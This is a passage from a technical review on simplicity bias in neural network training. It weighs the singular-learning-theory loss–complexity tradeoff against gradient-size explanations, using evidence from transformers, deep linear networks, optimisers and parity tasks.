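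This is good evidence that a tradeoff governs how features compete, but it doesn't explain why some features are simpler than others. The measure of complexity is based on how many examples it takes to learn a feature. A feature that is quick to learn because it produces large gradients will therefore count as simple too, so the result is also compatible with the gradient-size account. The features also don't correspond exactly to statistical orders. The watermark solution has to combine colour with the watermark, since neither predicts the label alone, but digit shapes differ in their means as well as in higher-order statistics.

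Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to reach, because a pretrained network already contains much of the structure that a fresh one would have to learn. That would explain why Refinetti and colleagues' pretrained ResNet18 learned CIFAR-10 faster. It is less clear why this network still used low-order statistics first, since its training on ImageNet should have made edges and shapes especially easy to use.

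Marty and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset rather than the length of training. They trained each network until its loss stopped improving, then compared networks trained on different numbers of images. Their result therefore describes the order in which solutions appear as the number of examples grows. It leaves open whether a single network, trained on one fixed dataset, would go through the same solutions in the same order.

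## Whether measured complexity rises as networks learn

If training follows the loss–complexity tradeoff, a network's local learning coefficient (LLC) should generally rise as its loss falls. Nobody can compute a real network's LLC exactly, because that would require measuring the volume of low-loss weight settings in millions of dimensions. Researchers instead estimate it at each checkpoint by randomly perturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss increases.

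### Estimating the LLC near a checkpoint

The estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced, is

λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*))

Here w* stands for the checkpoint's weights and L_n for the average loss on n examples. The average runs over nearby settings w, each with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

This is a Bayesian posterior with two changes. The factor β rescales the amount of data, so β = 2 would count every example twice. The last term keeps the samples close to w*, and γ sets how strongly.

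Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ because of how volume grows around a minimum. If the volume of settings within ε of the minimum loss is proportional to ε^λ, the density of settings with excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting these settings by exp(−nβε) gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). For a single weight with an excess loss of w², the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½, which is correct.

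Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of a random batch, pulls them slightly back towards w* and adds random noise. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a small language model, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. They set nβ to about 22, so an estimate of 11 would mean the disturbed networks had a loss 0.5 nats higher on average.

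The estimate depends on these settings, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the main tradeoff. A large nβ keeps the samples near w* and reduces bias, but the sampler moves so little that the estimates become noisy. If nβ is small, the sampler may move into the region around a different solution.

Checkpoints from the middle of training raise a harder problem, because the LLC has a definition only at a local minimum. Suppose the loss still slopes downhill in one direction, with slope g. The samples drift downhill, and that direction contributes

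−(nβg)²/γ

to the estimate, although a true LLC can't be negative. Raising γ shrinks this error but creates another. A direction in which the excess loss is hu²/2, where u is the distance from w*, should contribute ½. It actually contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

so with a strong γ the estimate depends on the curvature h, which the true LLC ignores.

Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once γ was large enough, and they regard the reason as an open problem. They suggest that the estimate may belong to a different loss function, whose gradient is zero at the current weights. Chen and Murfet's theorem about small modes makes this idea more precise. It implies that the estimate describes the network's fit to a simplified version of the data, and that β controls how much detail that version keeps. A network that has learned only bigrams could then be near a minimum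 for the simplified text but not for real text.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that they can't guarantee that the LLC values are accurate for transformers, but they expect the ranking to be right. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, far larger than the other networks in this section. They compressed checkpoints, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with higher LLCs tended to withstand less compression, and the relation was linear for bit reduction over much of training.

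They also proved that, under technical conditions, a two-part code can describe a dataset with a length only about λ log n greater than that of the ideal code. The estimates therefore seem to track how much information the weights hold. However, the compression test is not fully independent, because rounding the weights and adding noise to them both measure how much disturbance a network tolerates.

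### The stages of a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers, no feedforward blocks and about 3 million parameters on text from the Pile. They divided the run into stages using only the estimated LLC, starting a new stage wherever the curve levelled off, and then examined what the network had learned in each.

| Training steps | What the network learned | Estimated LLC |
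|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Bigrams | Rose |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens | Rose |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attending to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit | Fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit | Rose |

Around step 900, the network's predictions came closest to the bigram table, with a loss only 0.3 nats above the bigram entropy. Until then, deleting the network's information about token positions made almost no difference, as one would expect if it was using only the current token. In the next stage, its loss on common three- and four-token sequences fell relative to its loss on ordinary text at the same positions. The effect of the induction heads is visible in a passage about the Dursley family, whose name the tokeniser splits into three tokens. By step 17,000, the network had become better at completing the name once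 it had appeared in the passage.

These four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. Their exact boundaries depend on choices such as how much to smooth the curve and whether to measure its slope against time or the logarithm of time.

The tradeoff predicts that measured complexity will rise as a network moves from bigrams to longer sequences, as it does during the first two stages. The fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is harder to explain, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that it may involve interactions between heads.

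They found a much longer fall in the LLC of a second transformer, which had about 50,000 parameters. Each of its prompts contained examples of a hidden linear rule, and it had to apply the rule to a new input. The model first ignored the examples and predicted zero, then learned to infer the rule. Its LLC fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while performance on typical inputs kept improving and performance on unusually large inputs got worse. Many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero during this period, which made the output insensitive to many other weights and may explain part of the fall.

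The tradeoff between accuracy and complexity does not explain why a network would begin with a solution that is both less accurate and more complex than a later one. The smaller terms of the free-energy formula could explain it, but so could the difficulty of reaching the later solution by gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

They also leave the question of cause to future work. A change in the LLC that coincides with a change in behaviour may cause it, result from it or just be another way of detecting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers have matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used them to predict a transition.

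Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each attention head in the same kind of network, letting only that head's weights vary. These estimates were similar at first and then separated according to what the heads did. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more token sequences tended to end with higher LLCs. Induction heads ended with lower ones, which makes sense because they follow a short rule and don't have to store particular sequences.

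Yet the network learned this short rule after it had learned common sequences, so a low LLC does not by itself lead to early learning. The tradeoff can partly account for this because it depends on the complexity added per unit of loss saved. An induction head is useful only together with a previous-token head, whose complexity also counts. Testing this explanation would require measuring the added complexity and the loss saved for the whole circuit.

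A network's total LLC can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues estimated the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer. Such text contains only the simpler patterns a one-layer transformer can learn. These estimates began to diverge from those on real text at about step 6,500. They interpret the divergence as a relative loss of information about simple sequences. This interpretation fits Chang and Bergen's finding that bigram predictions became slightly harder to extract late in training.

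### Smaller tasks with known solutions

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies an autoencoder so small that some of its LLCs can be derived exactly. Each input is a list of six numbers, only one of which is nonzero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and then reconstructs it. In effect, it assigns each of the six positions an arrow in a plane, and the tips of the arrows tend to form regular polygons. The network represents all six positions when the tips form a hexagon, but ignores one of them when they form a pentagon.

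The pentagon has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. Representing the sixth position fixes three more parameters (the two coordinates of its arrow and a bias), each of which adds ½ to λ. The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, it switched between 600 and 700, so the theory works well for a Bayesian learner on this task.

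They then trained the autoencoder with SGD. The loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and at each drop the estimated LLC jumped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". To make this easier to see, they started the weights either near a high-loss square arrangement or at samples from the posterior for 100 examples.

SGD had the same 1,000 examples throughout, so the staircase did not come from a growing dataset. With that many examples, the posterior favoured the hexagon from the first step. Chen and colleagues did not observe SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon, although they allow that this may happen rarely.

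They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that whenever SGD jumps from one solution to another, the posterior should make the same jump at some sample size. The posterior may also make jumps that SGD doesn't, because a region of high loss between two solutions can keep SGD from crossing. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the jumps they saw and is inconclusive for two.

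In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They proved a version of the free-energy formula in which loss is replaced by regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the one achieved. They tested the formula's predictions on an agent that searches an 11 × 11 grid for a goal. In some episodes the goal was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere.

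| Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the goal when possible | 126 | 47 |
| Go directly to the goal | 329 | 85 |

These figures come from 25 runs at the settings that most often produced both transitions. At some other settings, the agent went directly from the first behaviour to the third. This tended to happen when rewards lost little value with time, so that moving at random sacrificed less reward. The tradeoff can explain the missing stage if the middle behaviour reduced regret too little for its complexity. But a smaller reduction in regret would also normally mean a smaller gradient towards the middle behaviour, so the gradient-size account can explain it too.

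The other exception occurred in every run. After the agent had learned to go directly to the goal, its LLC slowly declined while its behaviour and regret hardly changed. The free-energy formula allows for this, since it favours the simpler of two equally good solutions.

These two tasks are evidence about the tradeoff in general, but neither involves learning lower-order statistics before higher-order ones. Only the language model connects the tradeoff to the order in which networks learn statistics.

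### Whether SGD follows the posterior

One reason to treat SGD as approximately Bayesian is a derivation by Khan and Rue, cited by Levine, in which SGD and many other optimisers are approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. But the approximation may leave out the volume of good parameter settings in each region, which is what matters here. A posterior takes account of that volume, whereas SGD follows one setting at a time and has no direct measure of the volume around it.

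Noise could make up for this by letting the weights explore. The sampler used to estimate the LLC is gradient descent with added noise, and with suitable settings it samples from the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that such noise pulls the weights towards the more degenerate parts of a set of minima, which the posterior should favour according to singular learning theory. But that result concerns movement among equally good solutions, and learning trigrams after bigrams means moving to a better one. The noise in ordinary SGD is also different, because it comes from the choice of batch and varies with the data and the weights. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) is one attempt to connect SGD itself to singular learning theory.

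A third argument is empirical. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse rejects the objection that networks learn by gradient descent and not by Bayesian updating. He holds that training with SGD is roughly like picking at random from all the moderately sized weight settings that fit the training data. But this claim is about the end of training, and two procedures could reach similar final solutions after passing through different intermediate ones.

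The main argument against the premise comes from Kaarel Hänni's *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* (2024). Hänni argues that gradient descent finds a structure only if it can build it in small steps that each reduce the loss. He imagines a landscape with two craters that look identical near the bottom, where a long valley leads down into one and the other is isolated. A ball rolling downhill from a random starting point is much more likely to end up in the crater with the valley. Because the craters match near the bottom, they have the same loss and the same LLC, so neither quantity can explain the difference.

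The two kinds of learner can differ greatly on parity. In the earlier case of three relevant coordinates among 100, each example rules out about half of the wrong triples. A Bayesian learner that considers only the 161,700 possible triples would almost certainly identify the right one within 30 examples. Gradient descent, however, has no partial solution to build on.

In a reply included with Hänni's notes, Simon Pepin Lehalleur largely accepts the point and doubts that anyone claims SGD is simply Bayesian learning, except in toy models. Pepin Lehalleur instead argues that the geometry of the loss landscape controls how structures develop, and that the LLC is the most important quantity involved, but not the only one. This claim is more plausible, but it no longer implies that a network will switch solutions when their free energies cross.

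*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) relies on an even weaker assumption. It treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate small Bayesian model and samples from it to study the network at that point in training, without assuming that SGD reached the checkpoint in a Bayesian way. This justifies using the LLC as a measurement, but does not explain why one solution came before another.

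Skalse argues that a low LLC need not mean a simple function. The LLC depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and one can design a model in which a complicated polynomial has a lower LLC than a simple one. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet agreed that such models are possible, but replied that the LLC measures how much of a particular model's capacity it takes to represent something and is not meant to measure simplicity in the abstract. Skalse still expects low LLCs and simple functions to go together in neural networks. For research on the distributional simplicity bias, this is another reason to measure the LLCs of low-order solutions in the network concerned instead of assuming that they are low.

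Dmitry Vaintrob raises a problem that would remain even if SGD were perfectly Bayesian. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that the theory's formulas may become accurate only with far more data than anyone has, because real networks have so many parameters. Small imperfections matter too. The earlier example with an excess loss of a²b² has a λ of ½. Adding a tiny term, to make it

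a²b² + 0.0001(a² + b²)

raises λ to 1, since the loss now curves upward in both directions. Yet with well under 10,000 examples, the posterior would behave much as if λ were still ½. An estimate at a realistic amount of data can therefore be informative about the network without equalling the λ in Watanabe's theorem. Vaintrob accordingly values the experiments but does not count them as confirmation of the theory.

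### What a rising LLC would show

A rising LLC (λ) is weak evidence for the tradeoff because gradient descent can raise it without comparing free energies. Suppose a neuron multiplies d inputs by weights a₁ to a_d, adds them up and multiplies the total by b. If the right output is always zero, setting b to zero is enough, and λ is ½ for any d above one. If the right output is a particular weighted sum of the inputs, all d products of b and aᵢ must be correct, and λ is d/2. With 100 inputs, learning that weighted sum raises λ from ½ to 50, and gradient descent learns it by following the slope of the loss.

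The gradient-size account therefore also predicts that λ will usually rise as a network learns more directions in its data. Deep linear networks, which Chen and colleagues discuss as a precedent, likewise move towards more complex solutions under gradient descent. On either account, it would be surprising if a network learned bigrams and then longer sequences without any increase in its LLC.

A quantitative test would be more informative than checking whether complexity rises. Under the tradeoff, a network switches solutions when n/log n equals the added complexity divided by the reduction in loss. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the common-sequence stage ended about seven times as late as the bigram stage. Researchers could check whether the formula gives this ratio if they measured the LLC and the loss at each plateau and had an independent way to convert training steps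 into n. A better test would be to make a solution more complex without changing the initial gradient towards it. Under the tradeoff, the network should then learn that solution later, whereas the size of the initial gradient gives no reason to expect a delay.

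## Cases where the two explanations predict different orders

A good test compares two solutions where the one with the larger early gradient also adds more complexity per unit of loss removed, because the two explanations then predict different orders. Photographs and ordinary text seldom provide such a pair, so most of the evidence comes from simplified networks and artificial data, or from experiments that change the optimiser.

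### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, one after another, with no activation function between them. With two matrices, the output is W₂W₁x. This is still a linear function of x, but training two matrices together proceeds differently from training a single one.

Levine presents the standard solution, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Singular value decomposition then splits the correlation matrix E[yxᵀ] between targets and inputs into modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with a strength s. If the initial weights line up with these directions, the modes learn independently. The first layer contributes a factor b to a mode and the second layer a factor c, so the network's current estimate of s is a = bc, and the mode's loss is ½(s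 − bc)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

where τ sets the time scale. If b and c start out equal, they stay equal, so b² = c² = a. The product rule then gives the growth law

τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. With τ = 1 and a starting at 0.001, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5 and a mode of strength 0.25 at time 11. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached about 2% of its target. If the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps, with a plateau near a saddle before each new mode is learned.

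The gradient-size account predicts this order directly, but the tradeoff predicts it too. Learning a mode of strength s reduces the loss by s²/2. The complexity this adds depends on how many modes the network has already learned, and hardly on which mode comes next. For example, a 10 × 10 matrix has 19 free numbers if it contains one mode and 36 if it contains two, whatever their strengths. The strongest remaining mode therefore always removes the most loss for its complexity, so the observed order is weak evidence for either account. It also provides little information about higher-order statistics, because every mode comes from a correlation between one input and one output.

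The timing could be more informative than the order. If each free number adds ½ to λ, the crossover condition predicts that the two modes are learned at about 84 and 2,080 examples, a ratio of 25. The growth law predicts a ratio of about 3. But the tradeoff doesn't specify how training steps convert into examples, and a suitable conversion could turn one ratio into the other. A fair test would fit the conversion to one set of strengths and then use it to predict the timing for another.

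Two other features of these networks favour the gradient-size account. First, the stages appear without noise and with a fixed dataset, so nothing in the process resembles sampling from a posterior. Second, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that SGD noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode, but doesn't fundamentally alter the sequence of stages.

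The stages also depend on the initial weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed that very wide networks start near a saddle if their initial weights are small enough, and close to a perfect solution, far from any saddle, if the weights are larger. They conjectured that training from very small weights passes saddles of increasing rank (the number of modes learned), and proved a result about the path between the first two. With larger initial weights, the kernel stays nearly constant. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, it gives every mode the same relative speed, so the order disappears even though the loss and λ of each solution are unchanged.

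Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to other networks. They prove that any point where a narrow network stops learning corresponds to points where a wider network of the same design also stops. These points in the wider network are usually saddles. A wide network can therefore behave for a while like a network with one hidden unit, then like one with two. In this progression, a ReLU network's function gains kinks, and an attention layer gains active heads. Here too, the explanation for increasing complexity doesn't involve comparing free energies.

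Something similar may happen in much larger systems. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) discusses OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its early predictions look like the final three-dimensional structure flattened almost optimally onto fewer dimensions. The paper leaves open which theory of simplicity bias, if any, could have predicted this.

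### Measuring complexity at a saddle

Comparing the two explanations directly in deep linear networks would require knowing the complexity of the solution at each plateau, but the plateaus are at saddles, where the LLC is not defined. Levine leaves open the problem of finding a replacement and proving or refuting that it increases as the loss falls. One candidate he proposes is a two-sided exponent. It measures how fast the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below, shrinks as ε approaches zero. As a first check, he suggests running the usual LLC estimator along a simulated staircase.

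A small calculation suggests that the two-sided exponent won't increase during learning as hoped. With one mode and two weights, the saddle is at b = c = 0, and nearby losses differ from the saddle's by about s·b·c. The settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's cover an area proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the solution, where bc = s, the exponent is ½, so it falls as the network learns the mode. The exponent can't exceed 1 at any saddle with both uphill and downhill directions, because the settings with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface there, and the volume close to a surface shrinks no faster than ε. A useful definition will probably have to treat the downhill directions separately.

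### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

Changing the optimiser is a more promising test because it changes the size of the updates without changing the loss or λ of any solution. If early learning depends on update size, an optimiser that evens out the updates should weaken the order or reverse it. The tradeoff explanation gives no obvious reason to expect a change.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, keeps only the sign of each gradient. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, splits the update into modes and makes them all about the same size.

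*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon in deep linear networks. Under the simplified Muon, b and c grow at the same constant speed in every mode until the mode reaches its target s. If they start near zero, a grows as about t² and reaches s at time √s, so the weakest mode finishes first.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise from small batches restores the usual order. Without noise, the sign of a gradient is +1 whether the gradient is 0.1 or 0.2. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the average sign becomes about 0.08 for a gradient of 0.1 and 0.16 for a gradient of 0.2, which is nearly proportional to the gradient. For a two-layer network with strong noise, the paper's growth law becomes √a(s − a) after a change of time scale.

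| Optimiser | Growth of a | Time to half of target, s = 1 | Time to half of target, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2a(s − a) | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| Simplified Muon, no noise | 2√a until a = s | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Simplified Muon, strong noise | √a(s − a) | 1.7 | 3.3 |

All times are measured from a = 0.001. The units differ between rows, so times can only be compared within a row. The reversal in the middle row is strong evidence that update size controls the order in this model, but the modes it involves have the same statistical order.

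The evidence from larger networks mostly concerns the end of training. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a vision transformer with Muon and found that smaller batches led to weight matrices of lower effective rank, meaning that fewer directions accounted for most of each matrix. They found the same in a 162-million-parameter language model, but quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only about 0.6%.

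Dragutinović and colleagues also ran an experiment on handwritten digits. In each training image, the position of one extra pixel revealed the label, so a network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the shape for a long time, while one trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and relied on it more by the end. The pixel rule is easier to describe, and the pixel shows up as a difference in class means, so a preference for low-order statistics alone wouldn't obviously lead a network to learn the shape first.

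As the pixel got brighter, SGD went from doing better than Muon on ordinary digits to doing worse, which Dragutinović and colleagues attribute to SGD starting to concentrate on the pixel. This is hard to explain with the tradeoff. In a fully connected network, we can undo a brighter input by shrinking the weights attached to it, so every solution keeps the same loss and the same λ. Only the gradient changes, along with smaller terms that depend on the prior. The argument isn't exact for a convolutional network, whose filters process the pixel and the digit together, so repeating the experiment with a fully connected network would be a cleaner test.

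The evidence on Adam is mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer networks on points in which one class formed a single cluster on the left and the other formed two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The classes have different horizontal means, but vertically they differ only in variance and higher-order statistics. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate, while Adam learned a bent boundary that used both coordinates and was closer to the best possible one.

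Vasudeva and colleagues also used inputs of 50 bits. A complicated function of eight bits always gave the label, and one other bit had a correlation of 0.9 with the label. They trained networks with Adam and SGD to a similar training loss, then retrained the last layer and measured how well it could recover the complicated function. The correlation with that function was 0.87 after Adam and 0.51 after SGD. Adam had therefore learned more of the higher-order rule at a similar loss, but a comparison at one point in training doesn't show which rule either network learned first.

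Yet the distributional simplicity bias persists with Adam. Bardone and colleagues trained a U-Net with Adam, and it still used means and covariances first. Belrose and colleagues saw the same order with both adaptive optimisers and SGD.

Gradient noise may explain this. Suppose the noise in a weight's gradient has a typical size of 1, while the covariance contributes a signal of 0.01 and a fourth-order statistic contributes 0.0001. Adam divides both signals by about 1, because the noise dominates its estimate of the gradient's size, so the covariance signal remains a hundred times larger. This is an inference from the mechanism that Jacobs and Burkholz describe. One could test it by training the same network with Adam on much larger batches and checking whether higher-order statistics begin to matter sooner relative to low-order ones.

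Second-order methods, which also divide by the curvature of the loss, should have a stronger effect. On a quadratic loss, Newton's method shrinks every component of the error at the same rate, however small its gradient. If the gradient-size account is right, an accurate second-order method should weaken the order among components the network can already represent. It wouldn't necessarily help with directions the network hasn't found yet. The Gaussian clones used for image classifiers would be a natural way to test this prediction.

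### Parities

The parity of k hidden bits among d is a short rule, and a Bayesian learner that considers only such rules needs very few examples to find it. Gradient descent, however, gets almost no useful signal from the parity at first.

A rule that can be stated in few words may still need many weights. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a standard two-layer network needs at least k hidden neurons to represent the parity of k bits. Each neuron has d incoming weights, one per input bit, and the weights on irrelevant bits have to be right too. If each of these weights adds ½ to λ, the parity of three bits among 50 has a λ of about 75. Learning this parity lowers the loss by log 2 (0.69 nats) per example compared with guessing. The crossover condition then gives about 700 examples for d = 50 and about 1,600 for d = 100.

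The gradient-size account predicts a much steeper increase. Any method that relies on noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent largely does, needs at least about dᵏ computational steps. For three bits (k = 3), doubling d multiplies this minimum by 8.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of k bits out of d, where k was two, three or four and d was 10, 20 or 30. At some learning rate, each kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d that increased with k, close to the theoretical limit, and the growth was even steeper on larger problems. In most cases, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly.

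Over a million runs on one task, Barak and colleagues saw no lucky early successes. Networks with the same initial weights also took similar times to learn the task, even when they received different batches. Both results are evidence against the idea that the network wanders at random through weight space until it finds the solution. Such a random search would fit a Bayesian reading of SGD, in which noise explores the space and learning takes longer when the region of good solutions is smaller.

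The average gradient at the start is slightly different for relevant and irrelevant bits, and training slowly and steadily amplifies this difference long before the error changes. Barak and colleagues proved that, for a simplified network, the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the time before the network succeeds. A plateau in the loss is therefore poor evidence that nothing is changing inside the network.

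Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a network must learn without labels which strings occur. Suppose a dataset contains every string of 49 bits with an even number of 1s, all equally often. Any 48 of the bits look random. Knowing the parity rule shortens the description of each string by exactly one bit, so after ten strings a Bayesian learner that compares "all strings" with "even strings" favours the right answer by about 1,000 to 1.

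Gradient descent has no such advantage. Kumar and colleagues analysed a model with one adjustable number r, the probability that each bit of an even string gets flipped. The correct value is zero, and for d bits the gradient towards it is proportional to

(1 − 2r)ᵈ

At r = 0.4 and d = 49, this factor is about 6 × 10⁻³⁵. They also trained convolutional networks on 7 × 7 grids of bits from a model of quantum error correction, in which the number of failed checks is always even. When errors were frequent enough, the networks reproduced local patterns but not the overall parity.

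Parity tasks are the clearest evidence against the idea that SGD switches from one solution to another when their free energies cross. They show why a higher-order rule can be slow to learn. But because they have no useful low-order statistics, they don't show which one a network learns first when the data contain both a simple higher-order rule and a complicated low-order one.

### Correlated latent variables

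The mixed cumulant model allows a cleaner comparison of the two explanations. Its fourth-order direction v is hard for SGD to find when the latent variables are independent, and much easier when they are correlated. The comparison depends on whether the correlation also makes v less complex.

The correlation between the latent variables can't much change the number of weights involved, because a neuron has to specify a direction in d dimensions either way, which adds roughly d/2 to λ. But it may increase the amount by which learning v reduces the loss, because knowing the component along u now helps to predict the component along v. Suppose d = 1,000 and learning v reduces the loss by 0.1 nats when the latent variables are independent and 0.2 nats when they are correlated. The crossover condition then gives about 55,000 examples for the independent case and 25,000 for the correlated one.

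The tradeoff therefore gives a change by a factor of about two, whereas the theorem for a single neuron trained with SGD gives a factor of at least 20,000, ignoring constants. This comparison uses assumed savings rather than measured LLCs, but the savings would have to be enormously different for the two factors to match. Székely and colleagues' result also indicates that the difficulty lies in finding v by gradient descent, since a learner with unlimited computing power needs only about d examples even without the correlation.

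### Bigram tables and copying rules

Language models learn bigrams well before they learn to copy from the prompt with induction heads. On the gradient-size account, this is because a bigram prediction needs only the current token, whereas copying needs two layers that are of little use without each other, so each layer gets only a weak gradient while both are undeveloped.

The tradeoff seems to predict the opposite, because a copying rule needs far fewer weights than a bigram table. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and represents each position by 256 numbers. Storing bigrams through its input and output embeddings takes about 2.6 million weights. A copying circuit with two attention heads, each working with 32 numbers per position, takes about 66,000. If λ is proportional to the number of weights, the model should learn copying first if copying reduces the loss by at least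 1/39 as much as bigrams do. It probably does, because names and phrases often repeat in text.

But a network can learn the table in parts. Suppose a pair of tokens occurs once in 10,000 positions, and learning it raises the probability of the second token from 1% to 50%. That lowers the loss by about 0.0004 nats per token. If it adds ½ to λ, the ratio of added complexity to loss reduction is about 1,300. The copying circuit could add up to 33,000 to λ, so if it lowers the loss by 0.1 nats per token, its ratio could be as high as 330,000. At that ratio, common bigrams should be learned long before copying, as they are. A pair that occurs once in 10 million positions has a ratio of about 1.3 million and should be learned after copying.

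So loss saved per unit of complexity can explain the observed order if the network learns bigrams a few at a time and the copying circuit only as a whole. These numbers are illustrative, and replacing them would require estimates of the LLC for single bigrams or for the complete circuit. The prediction about rare pairs doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, since a rare pair also contributes little to the average gradient.

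The opposite order can also occur. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which the ability to learn from the prompt appears early and then fades, and other work in which models rely less on induction heads as they store each task in their weights. Models can evidently learn a compact rule before a large set of facts when each fact is rare enough.

One could distinguish the two accounts by building half of the circuit into the architecture. If every position had a copy of the previous token from the start, the network would need to learn only the matching head. This would roughly halve the added complexity, so the tradeoff account predicts that copying should appear after somewhat less than half as many examples. If the main obstacle is that learning each layer depends on the other, copying should appear far sooner than that.

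### The pattern-frequency explanation

Biderman and colleagues raise a third explanation, that networks favour unusually common patterns, which in natural data happen to be low-order. They offer this as a way to unify the distributional simplicity bias with spectral bias, but they don't test it.

Text is the best case for the idea. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k. With 10,000 words, the most common one makes up about 10% of the text and the least common about 0.001%. Words outside the top hundred together make up 47% of the text, so a model can't predict text well without learning them.

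*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) attributes much of SGD's slowness on language to this imbalance. The same thing happens when image classes have similarly unequal frequencies, and even in linear models. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a model that predicts the next token from the current one with a squared loss. The average gradient for predicting what follows a token is proportional to that token's frequency. With 10,000 tokens, gradient descent therefore takes 10,000 times as long to learn what follows the rarest token as what follows the most common one. Sign descent reduces this disadvantage because its step size doesn't depend on the frequency.

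All the statistics in that model are second-order, so frequency clearly matters even among statistics of the same order. But the effect of the optimiser suggests that frequency works through the size of the gradient, which would make it part of the gradient-size account. The tradeoff also predicts that networks learn common patterns first, so finding that they do is not evidence that frequency is a separate cause.

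Frequency also fails to explain the learning order when every pattern is equally common. In the parity task, each combination of the relevant bits occurs equally often and the rule holds in every example, yet networks learn it late. In the mixed cumulant model, every input contains both the covariance signal and the fourth-order signal, but SGD learns the covariance far sooner. Frequency may explain why low-order statistics are so useful in natural data, but something else must delay the learning of higher-order statistics in these artificial tasks.

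### A dataset that would separate the three

A small change to the mixed cumulant model would make the three explanations predict different orders. The latent variables stay independent, but the covariance signal along u is weak (β₂ = 0.3) and the fourth-order signal along v is strong (β₄ = 0.9). One signal appears in every input. The other appears in a random half of the inputs, and ordinary Gaussian noise replaces it in the rest. A network trains to distinguish these inputs from standard Gaussian ones.

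| Version | Covariance signal | Fourth-order signal | Learned first if gradient size decides | Learned first if the tradeoff decides | Learned first if frequency decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every input | Half of inputs | Covariance | Fourth-order | Covariance |
| B | Half of inputs | Every input | Covariance | Fourth-order | Fourth-order |

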